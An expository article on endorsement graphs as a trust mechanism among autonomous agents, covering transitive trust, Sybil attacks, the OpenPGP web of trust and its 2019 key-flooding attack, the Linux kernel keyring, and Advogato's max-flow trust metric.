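# Endorsement graphs as a trust mechanism among autonomous agents

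## How an agent can judge a stranger through endorsements

An endorsement graph records which agents vouch for which others. Its nodes are the agents, which can be people, companies or programs that act on their behalf. An endorsement is a signed or recorded statement by one agent that it vouches for another. Each endorsement is an edge from the first agent to the second, and may specify a strength or a subject. An agent that meets a stranger follows endorsements outward from agents it already trusts to see whether, and by what route, they reach the stranger. Researchers worked out much of the theory in the 1990s and 2000s for encryption keys, online shops and file-sharing networks, and have lately returned to it for agents built on large language models, which buy services and hire other agents.

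Suppose an agent A needs a batch of contracts translated, and an unknown agent T offers to do the job cheaply. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, describes a similar situation in which a tenant's agent has to deal with agents from unfamiliar vendors, running models whose origin it cannot inspect. Computer security can help establish whether somebody has compromised such a stranger. Endorsements can help A judge whether an uncompromised stranger is competent and worth relying on, which computer security does not settle. Saying that a program "trusts" T does not have to imply that the program has feelings. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, a paper on trust in computer security, suggests reading "believes", for automated agents, as "is authorised to act as if". On that reading, A trusts T when A's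 owner lets it act as if T will do the job properly.

### What A can go on

Agent A may not have to judge a stranger at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists the choices of an agent with a task: do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to an agent that has already earned its trust, or try a new agent. How much trust a new agent requires depends on how easily A can check the result. A needs little trust to accept code that comes with tests, but a good deal to accept a translation of contracts, since an agent able to check every clause could nearly have written the translation itself.

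If A does have to rely on T, the best evidence would be its own dealings with T, since personal experience typically carries more weight than second-hand reports (Jøsang, 2007, *Trust and Reputation Systems*). But A has never dealt with T. It could start T on small jobs, though a dishonest agent can do those well, cheat on a large one and then start again under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of the economics of reputation in agent markets, points out that when an identity needs nobody's permission, whoever controls the agent can drop it and create another at relatively low cost. The ruined reputation then does the controller no harm.

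A central authority could vouch for T, as a licensing board does for a doctor. Few methods work better where a diligent authority exists. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, that some agents already deal with unknown parties on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust*, Pavlovic (2008) cites empirical studies that found a larger share of unreliable or malicious merchants among web shops with certain kinds of trust certificate than among those without.

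A can also judge a stranger by its global reputation, a single score that is the same for every observer. In the version of eBay's system that *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System* describes, for example, a trader's reputation was the sum of the ratings its trading partners had given it over the last six months. A can read such a score quickly and needs no acquaintances to use it. But the score counts the ratings of complete strangers, and A cannot tell from the number alone who they were. Researchers have also proved that fake identities can distort any useful global score that treats all agents alike.

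A chain of endorsements gives agent A local trust, which is trust computed from A's own position in the graph. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) describes the basic procedure, which is old. A client with no experience of a provider asks referrers, and a referrer that has none either may ask further referrers. The agents from which the computation starts are its trust roots. In *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for identity and delegation among AI agents, each agent's operator chooses that agent's trust roots.

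An agent A can use endorsements to compute either a global or a local score for a stranger T. A global score counts every endorsement of T and is the same for all agents. A local score uses only the endorsements A can reach by following edges in the graph, so two agents in different positions may rate T differently without either having made an error.

### Direct trust and referral trust

B may vouch that D translates well. An agent that acts on this has direct trust in D: confidence that D will do a given thing well. Or B may vouch that D knows a good translator when it meets one, which supports referral trust, confidence that an agent judges others well. (Jøsang's term for direct trust is "functional trust"; there the word "direct" means that the trust comes from first-hand experience.)

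Jøsang illustrates the difference between direct and referral trust with a car repair. Alice needs a mechanic and asks Bob. Bob does not know one, but he believes that Claire does, and Claire recommends Eric. Only Eric will work on the car, so only the link from Claire to Eric needs direct trust. Alice relies on Bob's judgment about whom to ask, and Bob relies on Claire's judgment of mechanics, but neither Bob nor Claire needs to know how to repair a car. In general, the last link of a valid chain carries direct trust, and every earlier link carries referral trust. The subject of the last link must also fall within the subject of every earlier link, so Alice's confidence in Bob as a babysitter does not help her find a mechanic.

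It is easy to build software that confuses skill at a task with the ability to judge it, because the first looks like a qualification for the second. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may have a capability, and permission to use it, without knowing enough to evaluate whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before delegating work. Pavlovic separates the two kinds of trust in the data, with one network in which recommenders endorse each other and another in which they recommend shops. Jøsang concedes that practical systems may have to use only one kind of edge, since the detail needed to distinguish two is often unavailable and the mathematics becomes unwieldy.

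Chains also weaken with length. The simplest rule multiplies the strengths of the links, as *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* does. Pavlovic adds a penalty for each extra step. If the links of a chain have strengths δ₁ to δₙ, each between 0 and 1, the whole chain has strength

εⁿ⁻¹ × δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₙ

where ε, also between 0 and 1, sets the penalty (a smaller ε means a harsher one). Chains that fall below a chosen threshold drop out. With every link at 0.9, ε at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.2, a chain of two links comes to 0.65, a chain of five survives at 0.24, and a chain of six, at 0.17, does not. There is a good reason for a cut-off. About six steps of acquaintance are supposed to connect almost any two people, so a rule that accepted every six-step chain would connect nearly everybody to everybody and tell A nothing.

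### When trust carries over

The arithmetic depends on transitive trust, the rule that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A has some reason to trust C. Whether this rule is acceptable depends on how strong it is. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to any account of trust in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent or even knowledge.

Christianson's later paper illustrates the danger of transitive trust. Alice trusts Bob and believes that Rob is an attacker. Bob decides to trust Rob and does not tell Alice. If trust is transitive, Alice now trusts Rob, though she never agreed to it and may learn of it too late. She cannot control her risks because she has no way of knowing what they are.

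Christianson also describes a case, adapted from the 1997 paper, in which the entailment fails outright. Carol holds the backup key to Bob's presence in the cloud. In an emergency she destroys it, as Bob would want, and gives Alice a message for him saying that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means the key has been destroyed. Alice trusts Bob, and Bob is right to trust Carol, yet Alice would be wrong to believe what Carol told her. Bob has not betrayed Alice, since he has said nothing to her.

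These arguments count against systems that extend A's trust without its knowledge. They apply much less to a weaker principle, on which B's trust in C only makes it possible for A to trust C. An endorsement that A can read fits this weaker principle, because A sees that C vouches for M and can still decline to trust M. But A usually cannot see C's reasons for vouching, and those reasons matter.

In the model presented in *Trust and Transitivity* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2010), trust is always for a particular task. X trusts Y with a task when X's combined estimate of Y's ability, Y's willingness and the outside circumstances exceeds a threshold. Suppose Y trusts Z. X can adopt that trust if the task is the same, X and Y apply the same threshold, X knows that Y trusts Z, and X believes that Y is as good at evaluating others at the task as at doing it.

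The inference depends mostly on that belief about Y's judgement. Suppose John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to organise them. John can rely on her endorsement only if he assumes that her skill as an organiser means she can also pick organisers, which is reasonable but not certain. The assumption is much less reasonable when the tasks differ. A patient with an excellent doctor should not go to the doctor's mechanic if the doctor is naive about cars and is regularly swindled by mechanics.

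Y's endorsement of Z is better evidence of Z's ability than of Z's willingness to work hard for X. Z may work hard for Y out of friendship, gratitude or obligation, and X can count on none of these. In Christianson's example, Bob honestly recommends Carol's garage to Alice because he has had superb service there, but Carol treated him well because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that trust passes on more safely when Z serves Y only for money, since X can become a paying client too. A translation agent that charges by the page seems to fit this case. But even such an agent, if it wants endorsements, has a motive to treat well-connected clients better than the rest.

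### Fake identities and the example graph

So far, every endorser has been a separate party with some basis for its endorsement. But one party can forge many identities and secretly control them all. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this a Sybil attack, and the forged identities are called Sybil identities. Over a network, A sees only messages and keys, not the machines or people behind them, so it cannot tell from these whether two agents have the same owner.

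To keep out forged identities, a system can have established identities vouch for new ones, as in the OpenPGP web of trust for encryption keys, but Douceur objects that forged identities can vouch too. If A accepts any identity that q already accepted identities vouch for, an attacker that gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. A central authority that ties each identity to one party can prevent this. Without one, Douceur argues, prevention requires conditions that no large system meets, including that all parties have nearly identical resources.

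A small graph, called the example graph, shows how this affects A. A endorses B and C, and B endorses D. All four are honest, but M deceives C, perhaps by doing a few jobs well, and C endorses M. M controls twenty fake agents, F1 to F20, and endorses them all. All twenty endorse T, the translator with the cheap offer.

| Endorser | Endorses |
|---|---|
| A | B, C |
| B | D |
| C | M (by mistake) |
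| M | F1 to F20 |
| Each of F1 to F20 | T |

T has twenty endorsers, while B, C, D and M have one each, so a public ranking by number of endorsers puts T far ahead of every honest agent in the graph. T has no standing with B, however, because B endorses only D, and D endorses no one. A has twenty paths to T, but each one goes through C, then M, then one of the fakes. All of A's evidence about T therefore depends on one mistake, C's endorsement of M.

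Suppose A estimates a one-in-ten chance that C has made a mistake. If twenty independent endorsers each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about T, they would all be wrong once in 10²⁰ cases. Here all twenty paths depend on C, so they fail together one time in ten, and M could add a thousand more fakes without improving the evidence.

C's endorsement of M is an attack edge, an endorsement that an honest agent gives to an agent controlled by an attacker. It is also a cut, a set of edges (here just one) whose removal separates one part of the graph from another. Removing it leaves A, B, C and D on one side and M, the fakes and T on the other, with no path from A to any of them. A could get the same protection by withdrawing its own endorsement of C, but would then lose whatever C is right about. The attacker can freely create edges on its own side of the cut, but to add one across the cut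 it has to deceive another honest agent, or C again, which takes work.

A stricter acceptance rule helps only up to a point. If A requires endorsements from two agents it already accepts, it rejects M, which only C endorses, but it also rejects D, an honest agent that only B endorses. And if M and a second agent with the same owner each deceived both B and C, A would accept the pair, who could then endorse all the fakes and get them accepted too.

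Nor does starting from A's own trust roots solve the problem by itself, since the method of combining paths matters as much. *NostrAgent* treats each path as independent evidence. A path p with |p| edges contributes its link strengths multiplied together and then by 0.5 to the power |p|, and the total is

trust = 1 − ∏ (1 − contribution of path p)

over all paths of up to four edges. Put every link in the example graph at full strength. B then scores 0.5 with A, and D scores 0.25. Each path to T contributes only 0.0625, but there are twenty of them, and together they give T about 0.72, more than B, whom A endorses directly. The design does set a minimum cost for each identity, which makes a swarm of fakes more expensive, and *NostrAgent* accordingly calls the scheme a deterrent to Sybil attacks, short of formal resistance.

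Max-flow methods take the cut into account by giving each edge a capacity, a limit on how much trust can pass along it. No more trust can reach a stranger than the narrowest cut allows. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates service providers for AI agents from payment records, treating past payments as endorsements and starting each buyer's ratings from its own trusted network. One of its three methods is a max-flow rating. The data cover 66 million agent transactions over 157 days on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost the attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending and was around 23 times harder than under collaborative filtering, the standard method, which relies on similarity between buyers.

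## The OpenPGP web of trust

One of the earliest endorsement graphs on the internet grew out of encrypted email. In the 1992 manual for version 2.0 of his encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), Phil Zimmermann proposed that users vouch for one another's keys. The scheme became known as the web of trust. OpenPGP is the open standard based on PGP, and GnuPG is a widely used free program that follows it.

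Each OpenPGP user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message to D with D's public key, but only D's private key will decrypt it. D can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. This doesn't prove that a key labeled with D's name belongs to D. M can create a key, label it with D's name and upload it to a key server, a public directory that does not verify names. If A encrypts a letter with that key, M can read it but D cannot.

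In *Transitive trust and MLM*, Hal Finney (1996) compared two ways of tying keys to people. Most corporate systems of the time used a hierarchy, in which a root authority certifies lower authorities and the lowest authorities sign users' keys. PGP has no hierarchy, and each user decides whose signatures on other people's keys to accept.

### From signature to valid key

An endorsement in this web is a signature on a key. When B signs D's key, B states that the key belongs to the person named on it. B should check this before signing, usually by meeting D and comparing the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key.

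A's program records validity and owner trust separately. Validity is A's confidence that a key belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is A's opinion of how carefully that person checks other keys before signing them, so it is a form of referral trust. A sets owner trust by hand for each person, choosing one of the four levels in GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring*: unknown, none, marginal and full. ERC-8107, a proposed standard for AI agents, uses OpenPGP's trust levels. A's introducers are the people whose signatures A relies on.

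The program starts from A's own key, the trust root, and accepts any key that A has signed. It accepts a further key if one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones have signed it. The introducers' own keys must already be valid, and the chain of signatures back to A's key may have at most five steps. A can change all these numbers.

The handbook works through a case in which two marginal introducers are enough to validate a key and a chain may have at most three steps. Alice has signed the keys of Blake and Dharma, who have both signed Chloe's. She trusts Dharma and Chloe marginally but has not given Blake any owner trust, so only Dharma's signature on Chloe's key counts. Chloe's signature on Francis's key doesn't count either, because her own key is not fully valid. If Alice also trusts Blake marginally, Chloe's key becomes valid, and Chloe's and Dharma's signatures together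 validate Francis's key. Geoff's key stays invalid even if Alice fully trusts Blake, Chloe and Elena, because it is four steps away.

A chain of signatures alone is therefore not enough. In Finney's example, Alice signs Bob's key, Bob signs Clara's and Clara signs Don's. Alice trusts Bob as an introducer, and Bob trusts Clara, but Alice does not know Clara, so Clara's signature on Don's key is worthless to Alice. Finney had discussed the design with Zimmermann, who insisted that "trust is not transitive". Christianson and Harbison made a similar but more general objection a year after Finney's post.

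Finney compared long chains to multi-level marketing, in which successful sellers must also teach their recruits to sell and to teach others. If trust were transitive, Bob would have to check keys carefully, judge whether Clara does, and judge whether Clara can judge the next signer. Finney considered this a serious weakness of the hierarchies, because a root authority has to make sure that every authority below it teaches the next one to be just as careful.

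PGP also keeps owner trust private by removing it whenever a user exports a key, partly to avoid transitive trust and partly for social reasons. Finney pointed out that people might be offended to learn that a friend did not trust them, or feel pressured to declare trust in someone powerful. Published signatures do not have this protection.

### Delegating the power to introduce

Later versions of PGP added trust signatures, which relax Zimmermann's rule with the user's consent. With a trust signature, A vouches for B's key and also authorises B to introduce others. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022), a draft specification based on the program Sequoia, defines how far this authority reaches. An ordinary signature has depth 0. A signature of depth 1 makes B an introducer, and one of depth 2 also lets B appoint introducers of depth 1. A can restrict B's authority to certain names, such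 as email addresses at one company.

Suppose Alice gives Bob depth 2, Bob gives Carol depth 2, Carol gives Dave depth 2 and Dave gives Ed depth 2. Bob cannot pass on more authority than he received, so for Alice, Carol is an introducer of depth 1 only. Alice's program accepts Dave's key because Carol signed it, but Dave is not an introducer for Alice, so the program does not accept Ed's key.

Trust signatures also have an amount, usually 120 for full trust and 60 for partial trust. A path's amount is the smallest amount along it, and Walfield combines paths by maximum flow, with the amounts as capacities. Walfield treats the amount as a quantity of evidence. A probability of being right would poorly describe an attacker who makes no mistakes and lies when lying helps.

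*OpenPGP* (Wouters et al., 2024), the current standard, retains trust signatures, and GnuPG uses them by default. But Walfield notes that PGP and GnuPG follow different rules for the web of trust and that neither documents them. Two programs with the same signatures and settings may therefore give different results for the same key.

### The rule in the example graph

In OpenPGP, each endorsement in the example graph corresponds to a signature on a key. A has signed the keys of B and C, so both are valid. If A trusts B and C fully as introducers, D's key becomes valid through B, and M's through C. A has not assigned M any owner trust, so M's twenty signatures are ignored, and neither the fakes' keys nor T's becomes valid. The limit on chain length would not exclude T, which is only four steps from A. If A trusts B and C only marginally, A's program rejects both D's key and M's, because each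 has one marginal signature and needs three.

With trust signatures, A can accept T's key only if A gives C a depth of at least 3, C gives M at least 2, and M gives the fakes at least 1. If A gave C a trust amount of only 60, all twenty paths would share that 60, and T's key would remain partially authenticated no matter how many fakes M added.

Even if T's key became valid, A would learn only that it belongs to someone called T. In the first section C was wrong about M's work, but C can correctly sign M's key if M really is called M, so a cheat can hold a valid key. Thomas Gleixner, writing as tglx (2011), insisted on this when fellow kernel developers were building a web of trust for the Linux kernel. If Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, signed a developer's key, Gleixner could be fairly sure who was using it. He did not think the signature entitled the developer to an account on the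 project's servers, or to anything else.

Owner trust is closer to a judgement of a person, but it covers only how carefully that person checks keys. Agent A could use the web of trust to check that it is dealing with the same T that somebody recommended, but it would need other evidence that T can translate a contract.

### The shape of the real graph

Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, analysed a copy of the public key servers from November 2009. It held 2,513,677 keys but only 703,142 signatures, or 0.28 per key, so most keys could not take part in any chain. The largest group in which every key could reach every other through signatures, often called the strong set, had 39,796 keys, about 1.6% of all keys. Its keys averaged 7.58 signatures each, and 69% of the signatures were reciprocated, as one would expect when two people meet and check each other's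 keys.

Two of the three keys with the most signatures belonged to organisations. CAcert, a community that issues free certificates, had signed 1,507 keys, and the German magazine *c't* had signed 1,348. The people around these hubs had few links to one another. Elsewhere the graph consisted of tight local groups, such as one of 287 keys with mostly Austrian email addresses and ten signatures per key. The survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) summarises earlier work by Guardiola and colleagues, who found the network extremely fragile against attack, though its strongly connected parts were almost unaffected.

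Richters and Peixoto also asked whether trust can spread through a very large network at all. In their model, too, a chain is worth the product of its links' strengths. In a sparse random network, the typical distance between two agents grows with the logarithm of the network's size. If every link falls short of 1, the average trust between two agents therefore shrinks towards zero as the network grows. It survives only if some links carry absolute trust, a strength of exactly 1. The fraction of such links has to exceed

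γ* = 1/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of endorsements each agent gives. At that point each agent gives on average one endorsement of absolute trust. Above it these links join into a cluster that spans a sizeable part of the network, and chains inside the cluster lose nothing with length. A random network as dense as the strong set would need absolute trust on about 13% of its links.

Strictly, the threshold applies only to networks of unlimited size. In simulations with a million agents, average trust stayed above zero even without absolute links, because the distances between agents were still short. The result therefore does not imply that a web of 40,000 keys had to fail. It does expose a trade-off, since a link that passes on trust without loss does the same with mistakes.

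OpenPGP lets signers record how carefully they checked a key, but Richters and Peixoto found that users universally ignored the option, so the strength of the real links is unknown. By default, GnuPG signatures make "no particular claim" about the check. GnuPG accepts these signatures but rejects those whose makers admit that they did not verify the key. Richters and Peixoto therefore gave most signatures a strength of one half and tried several ways of placing the absolute links. Average trust was highest when these links lay on the busiest routes, through the hubs, and lowest when they lay inside tight groups. But relying on hubs makes fraud easier, because a dishonest party has to convince only a few signers.

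Richters and Peixoto score a stranger by averaging the opinions of everyone who has endorsed it, weighting each endorser by the best chain that leads to that endorser. With every link in the example graph at 0.9, D scores 0.81 and T scores 0.66. T's score is the same with twenty fake identities as with one, whereas in *NostrAgent* each extra path raised it.

### Junk signatures

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached huge numbers of junk signatures to the public keys of two OpenPGP contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. According to Hansen, importing one of these keys into a vulnerable program would very likely break the program in ways that were hard to trace. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor recalled earlier cases, including about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer, but none on this scale.

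The attackers' signatures added nothing to a key's validity, because the acceptance rule gives no weight to signatures from strangers. But anybody could attach a signature to anybody's key, and a program had to download and process the signatures before it could disregard them, so the attackers did not need to deceive anyone.

The key servers copied their contents to one another, which made the flood hard to stop. Gallagher (2019) explained in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that every server would have to refuse the same uploads, since any server that accepted them would spread them to the rest. Hansen told the news site PortSwigger, in *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust*, that the design had seemed sound in the early 1990s and that contributors had known of its problems for well over a decade.

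In July 2019 GnuPG's developers changed its defaults so that it keeps only the owner's own signatures on keys it fetches from a key server. This stopped the flooding, but it also removed other people's signatures, which GnuPG needs to build chains of trust. Users who wanted a web of trust then had to get those signatures another way or change the settings.

Some software moved to a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which at its launch also left out other people's signatures. Ross (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, reported that the software collection Nixpkgs had made it the default and that two email encryption tools would soon follow. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised abandoning key servers and deploying WKD, a system in which the domain of an email address supplies the key. Users then rely on whoever runs the domain and need no introducers.

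### Why people stopped signing keys

The decline began before the flooding. Henk Penning counted about 18,000 keys in the strong set in early 2003 and about 62,000 at the beginning of 2018, but only about 57,500 in May 2019, a month before the attack.

The work involved probably matters more, since users have to meet, check fingerprints, sign keys and then assign owner trust to each introducer. GnuPG's *How to change the configuration* cites anecdotal evidence that even security-conscious users rarely do this thoroughly. They tend to accept the first key they see for an address and become suspicious if it later changes. This takes hardly any effort but protects much less, because the first key may be false.

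The effort also brought most users little benefit. Finney complained in 1996 that the web might work in a small group, but that someone who read an interesting post by a stranger would hardly ever know anyone who had signed the stranger's key. The figures from 2009 support this. Users could always validate a friend's key without the web, by meeting the friend.

Users also could not tell how good a distant signature was. In the mailing-list thread *kernel.org status* (2011), Frank Eigler argued that reliable identity in the web was "only one hop deep", because nobody can see how rigorously somebody else checked. In the same thread, Jon Masters said he had stopped going to key-signing parties, where people meet to sign one another's keys, after realising that they were "mostly a show". Another participant described people who checked fingerprints on the key server, fetched the keys later and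 signed them without checking again. These accounts come from a few developers and do not show how common careless signing was.

Many old signatures also have a technical weakness. A signature covers a hash, a short digest of the signed data, and these signatures use the outdated hash function SHA-1. On a security mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that OpenPGP was still safe because known attacks can only produce two new documents that share a hash, and cannot match the hash of an existing document. Verbücheln (2026), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, replied that this is enough to attack key signatures. An attacker can prepare two identities with the same hash and get people to sign one of them, and the signatures will also be valid for the other.

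In December 2025, Peter Gutmann asked on the same list whether anything still used the "cobweb of trust". Henrik Ahlgren suggested the keyring of the Debian Linux developers, who still hold key-signing parties. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel.

### The Linux kernel in 2026

The kernel developers came to depend on the web of trust after attackers compromised the core systems of kernel.org in 2011. The *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* explains that the administrators now assume any part of the infrastructure may be compromised at any time, and place their trust in the developers' keys. Flooding did not threaten this arrangement much. Ryabitsev, who maintains the kernel's collection of keys, doubted in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019) that an attack on the key servers could block kernel development, since hardly any kernel developers used those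 servers to refresh their keys.

The kernel's web is centred on Torvalds. The *Kernel developer PGP keyring* admits a new key only if someone already in the collection has signed it, so every key traces back to Torvalds, and its instructions include giving his key full owner trust. According to *Getting a kernel.org account*, accounts are open only to maintainers and prominent developers, and require signatures from two account holders. The signatures establish who an applicant is, and the administrators decide separately whether that person should have an account, much as Gleixner wanted.

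Signers no longer need to inspect passports. By signing, they state that they have worked with the applicant and vouch for the applicant's identity. They may confirm that identity on a video call, either by recognising the applicant's appearance or by discussing past work on the kernel, and the instructions warn them about deepfakes. This suits a project whose members often know one another only through code, but an impostor could do real work under a false name for years and then discuss it convincingly on camera.

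The attack on XZ, a widely used Linux utility, is an example of that danger. An invented developer spent two years gaining maintainer status in the project and came close to spreading malicious code through it. The case prompted the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel, to look for a replacement for the web of trust. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* gives two further reasons to replace it. The graph is useful only if it is public, but people may want to keep some relationships private, and Ryabitsev's manual upkeep would not scale to hundreds of other projects.

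Under the planned system, developers would exchange digital credentials through software agents and use cryptographic proofs to show that they are real, distinct people without revealing more. In their 7 October conference talk, *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised to demonstrate that the system was ready for the kernel to adopt. Such proofs would make it harder for one person to pose as several developers, but would not show that a real developer is honest.

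LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review on 8 October. In late October, the old rule still required new developers to get a signature from someone already in the keyring. The log of the *Kernel developers PGP keys* shows administrators adding new keys every few days and removing SHA-1 signatures from old ones.

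## Advogato and the use of network flow

By default, GnuPG accepts a key on the signature of a single fully trusted introducer, so an attacker who fools that introducer can get a false key accepted. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, asked how many people an attacker would have to subvert under better rules. They called such a rule a trust metric: a function that takes an endorsement graph, a source and a target, and returns a number for how much the source should trust the target. The source accepts the target if the number reaches a threshold. In late 1999 Raph Levien used a related metric on Advogato, a website where free software developers vouched for one another.

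### The price of a forgery

An attacker can subvert an endorser in two ways. In a node attack, the attacker steals the endorser's private key and can then sign anything with it. In an edge attack, the attacker only tricks the endorser into vouching for an agent the attacker controls, as M did with C in the example graph. Levien and Aiken assume that a tricked endorser accepts the attacker's key as an introducer but does not sign the forgery itself.

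No metric can resist a large enough node attack. Suppose every key has d endorsements. The attacker picks a key that most people accept, steals the private keys of its d endorsers and uses them to endorse a forgery. The attacker also suppresses the endorsements of the genuine key. The forgery then takes the genuine key's place in the graph, so a metric that depends only on the graph's shape must give it the same result the genuine key would have received.

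An edge attack can cost much more. The attacker needs d false introducers to stand in for the d genuine endorsers, and each of them needs d endorsements from honest people. That makes d² in all, or fewer if the genuine endorsers have some of their own endorsers in common. Levien and Aiken write the number as αd² and expect α to lie between 0.5 and 1. With ten endorsements for each key and an α of 0.5, a successful attack requires:

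| Metric | Keys to steal | or: endorsers to trick | False endorsements from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Reiter and Stubblebine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum flow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum flow, tuned against edge attacks | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Best possible | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The shortest-path metric rates a target by the length of the shortest chain that leads to it, so one false endorsement is enough to raise the target's rating. In Ueli Maurer's metric, which Levien and Aiken simplified, every endorsement has some probability of being sound, and the target's score is the probability that a chain of sound endorsements reaches it. Extra chains raise the score even when they all run through one agent, so an attacker who needs ten false endorsements can get all ten from a single agent. *NostrAgent*'s formula has the same weakness.

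Michael Reiter and Stuart Stubblebine counted only chains that share no intermediate agents. By that count, A has one chain to T. If a source requires k such chains, an attacker who subverts fewer than k agents will fail, because each subverted agent can supply only one chain.

Reiter and Stubblebine also ignored chains above a certain length. Levien and Aiken argue that this does not help a source that wants to accept most honest targets. The limit leaves fewer chains to count, so the source has to lower its threshold, which makes attacks easier. They concede that a limit may help a source that accepts only a few targets.

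### Maximum flow and the smallest cut

Counting independent chains is a special case of the maximum flow problem. Trust flows from the source along the endorsements, and each agent on the way has a capacity, which limits how much can pass through it. The Ford-Fulkerson algorithm finds the largest possible flow by repeatedly finding a path with spare capacity and sending as much along it as it can carry, rerouting earlier flow where that makes room. It stops when no such path remains. If every intermediate agent has a capacity of 1, the maximum flow equals the largest number of chains that share no intermediate agent.

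All of the flow has to cross every cut, so it cannot exceed the capacity of any of them. When the algorithm stops, the nodes it can still reach from the source form one side of a cut, and every edge leading across that cut is full. The flow therefore equals the capacity of that cut, and no other cut can have a smaller capacity. Flow suits the problem because fake accounts behind a cut cannot increase its capacity.

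The drawback of equal capacities is that a source that endorses only two agents can have at most two independent chains to anyone, however many endorsers the target has. Levien and Aiken therefore raised the capacities near the source. In one of their examples, the source endorses two agents and the target has three endorsers. The source's two neighbours have a capacity of 1/2 each, the other agents have 1/3 each, and the target needs a flow of 1. An attacker who subverts two agents succeeds only by picking the source's two neighbours, and even then deceives few other sources, because most have different neighbours.

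The method also needs targets with many endorsers. In the OpenPGP web of the mid-1990s, about 35% of the keys in the strongly connected part had only one endorser. A source could either reject all of these keys or risk accepting a forgery whenever someone stole a single key.

### From one target to a whole group

The table shows the effort needed for a single forgery. Twigg and Dimmock, in *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, instead measure the effort per forgery, which can be much lower because ten stolen keys can endorse a hundred forgeries as easily as one. The cut limits how much trust each fake can receive, but it doesn't limit how many fakes can receive that much. In the example graph with equal capacities of 1, one unit of trust can flow from A through C and M to F1, so A accepts F1 if it requires one unit. The same unit is available again when A tests F2 and each of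 the other fakes, so A can accept all twenty.

In the draft thesis *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2004) concluded that every metric that tests targets one at a time fails in this way. The alternative is a group trust metric, which decides about all agents in one calculation, so the fakes have to share the flow that crosses the cut. Levien also thought Douceur was wrong to infer that a large network needs a central identity service. A group metric can limit how many fakes get in, though it cannot keep them all out.

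### How Advogato chose its members

Members of Advogato certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. According to the site's February 2000 description of its metric, reposted in *Advogato's Trust Metric concept* (2007), a program used these certificates to set each member's level. It ran the same calculation three times: on all certificates, on those for Journeyer and above, and on those for Master alone. Each member received the highest level at which the calculation accepted them.

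Trust started from a notional seed linked to the four accounts raph, miguel, federico and alan. The seed had a capacity of 800. Accounts one or two steps away had 200, and those three steps away had 50. Capacity then fell to 12, 4 and 2 at four, five and six steps, and accounts farther away had 1.

Standard flow algorithms put limits on edges and send all flow to one destination, so the program converts the graph to that form. It splits each account x into two nodes, x− and x+. Certificates from other accounts enter at x−, and certificates from x leave at x+. If x has capacity c, an edge of capacity c − 1 runs from x− to x+, and an edge of capacity 1 runs from x− to a shared destination called the "supersink". Certificates themselves have unlimited capacity. Each account can therefore keep one unit of trust and pass on the rest. The program computes the maximum flow to the supersink, always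 choosing the shortest available path, which ensures that no account passes on trust without keeping a unit. It accepts every account that keeps one.

With A as the seed, Advogato's capacities would be far too large for the example graph. C could pass on 199 units, enough for M, all twenty fakes and T. The mechanism is easier to see with smaller numbers, so here A has a capacity of 12, agents one step away have 5, those two steps away have 3, those three steps away have 2, and those four steps away have 1.

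| Agent | Capacity | Receives | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two of the fakes | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| The other eighteen | 2 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation accepts all four honest agents, including D, whom a rule requiring two endorsers would have rejected. M is also accepted but can pass on only two units, which go to two fakes and leave nothing for T. Adding a thousand more fakes would not raise that limit. The smallest cut consists of the five single units that A, B, C, D and M keep and the two units that M may pass on, which confirms the total of seven.

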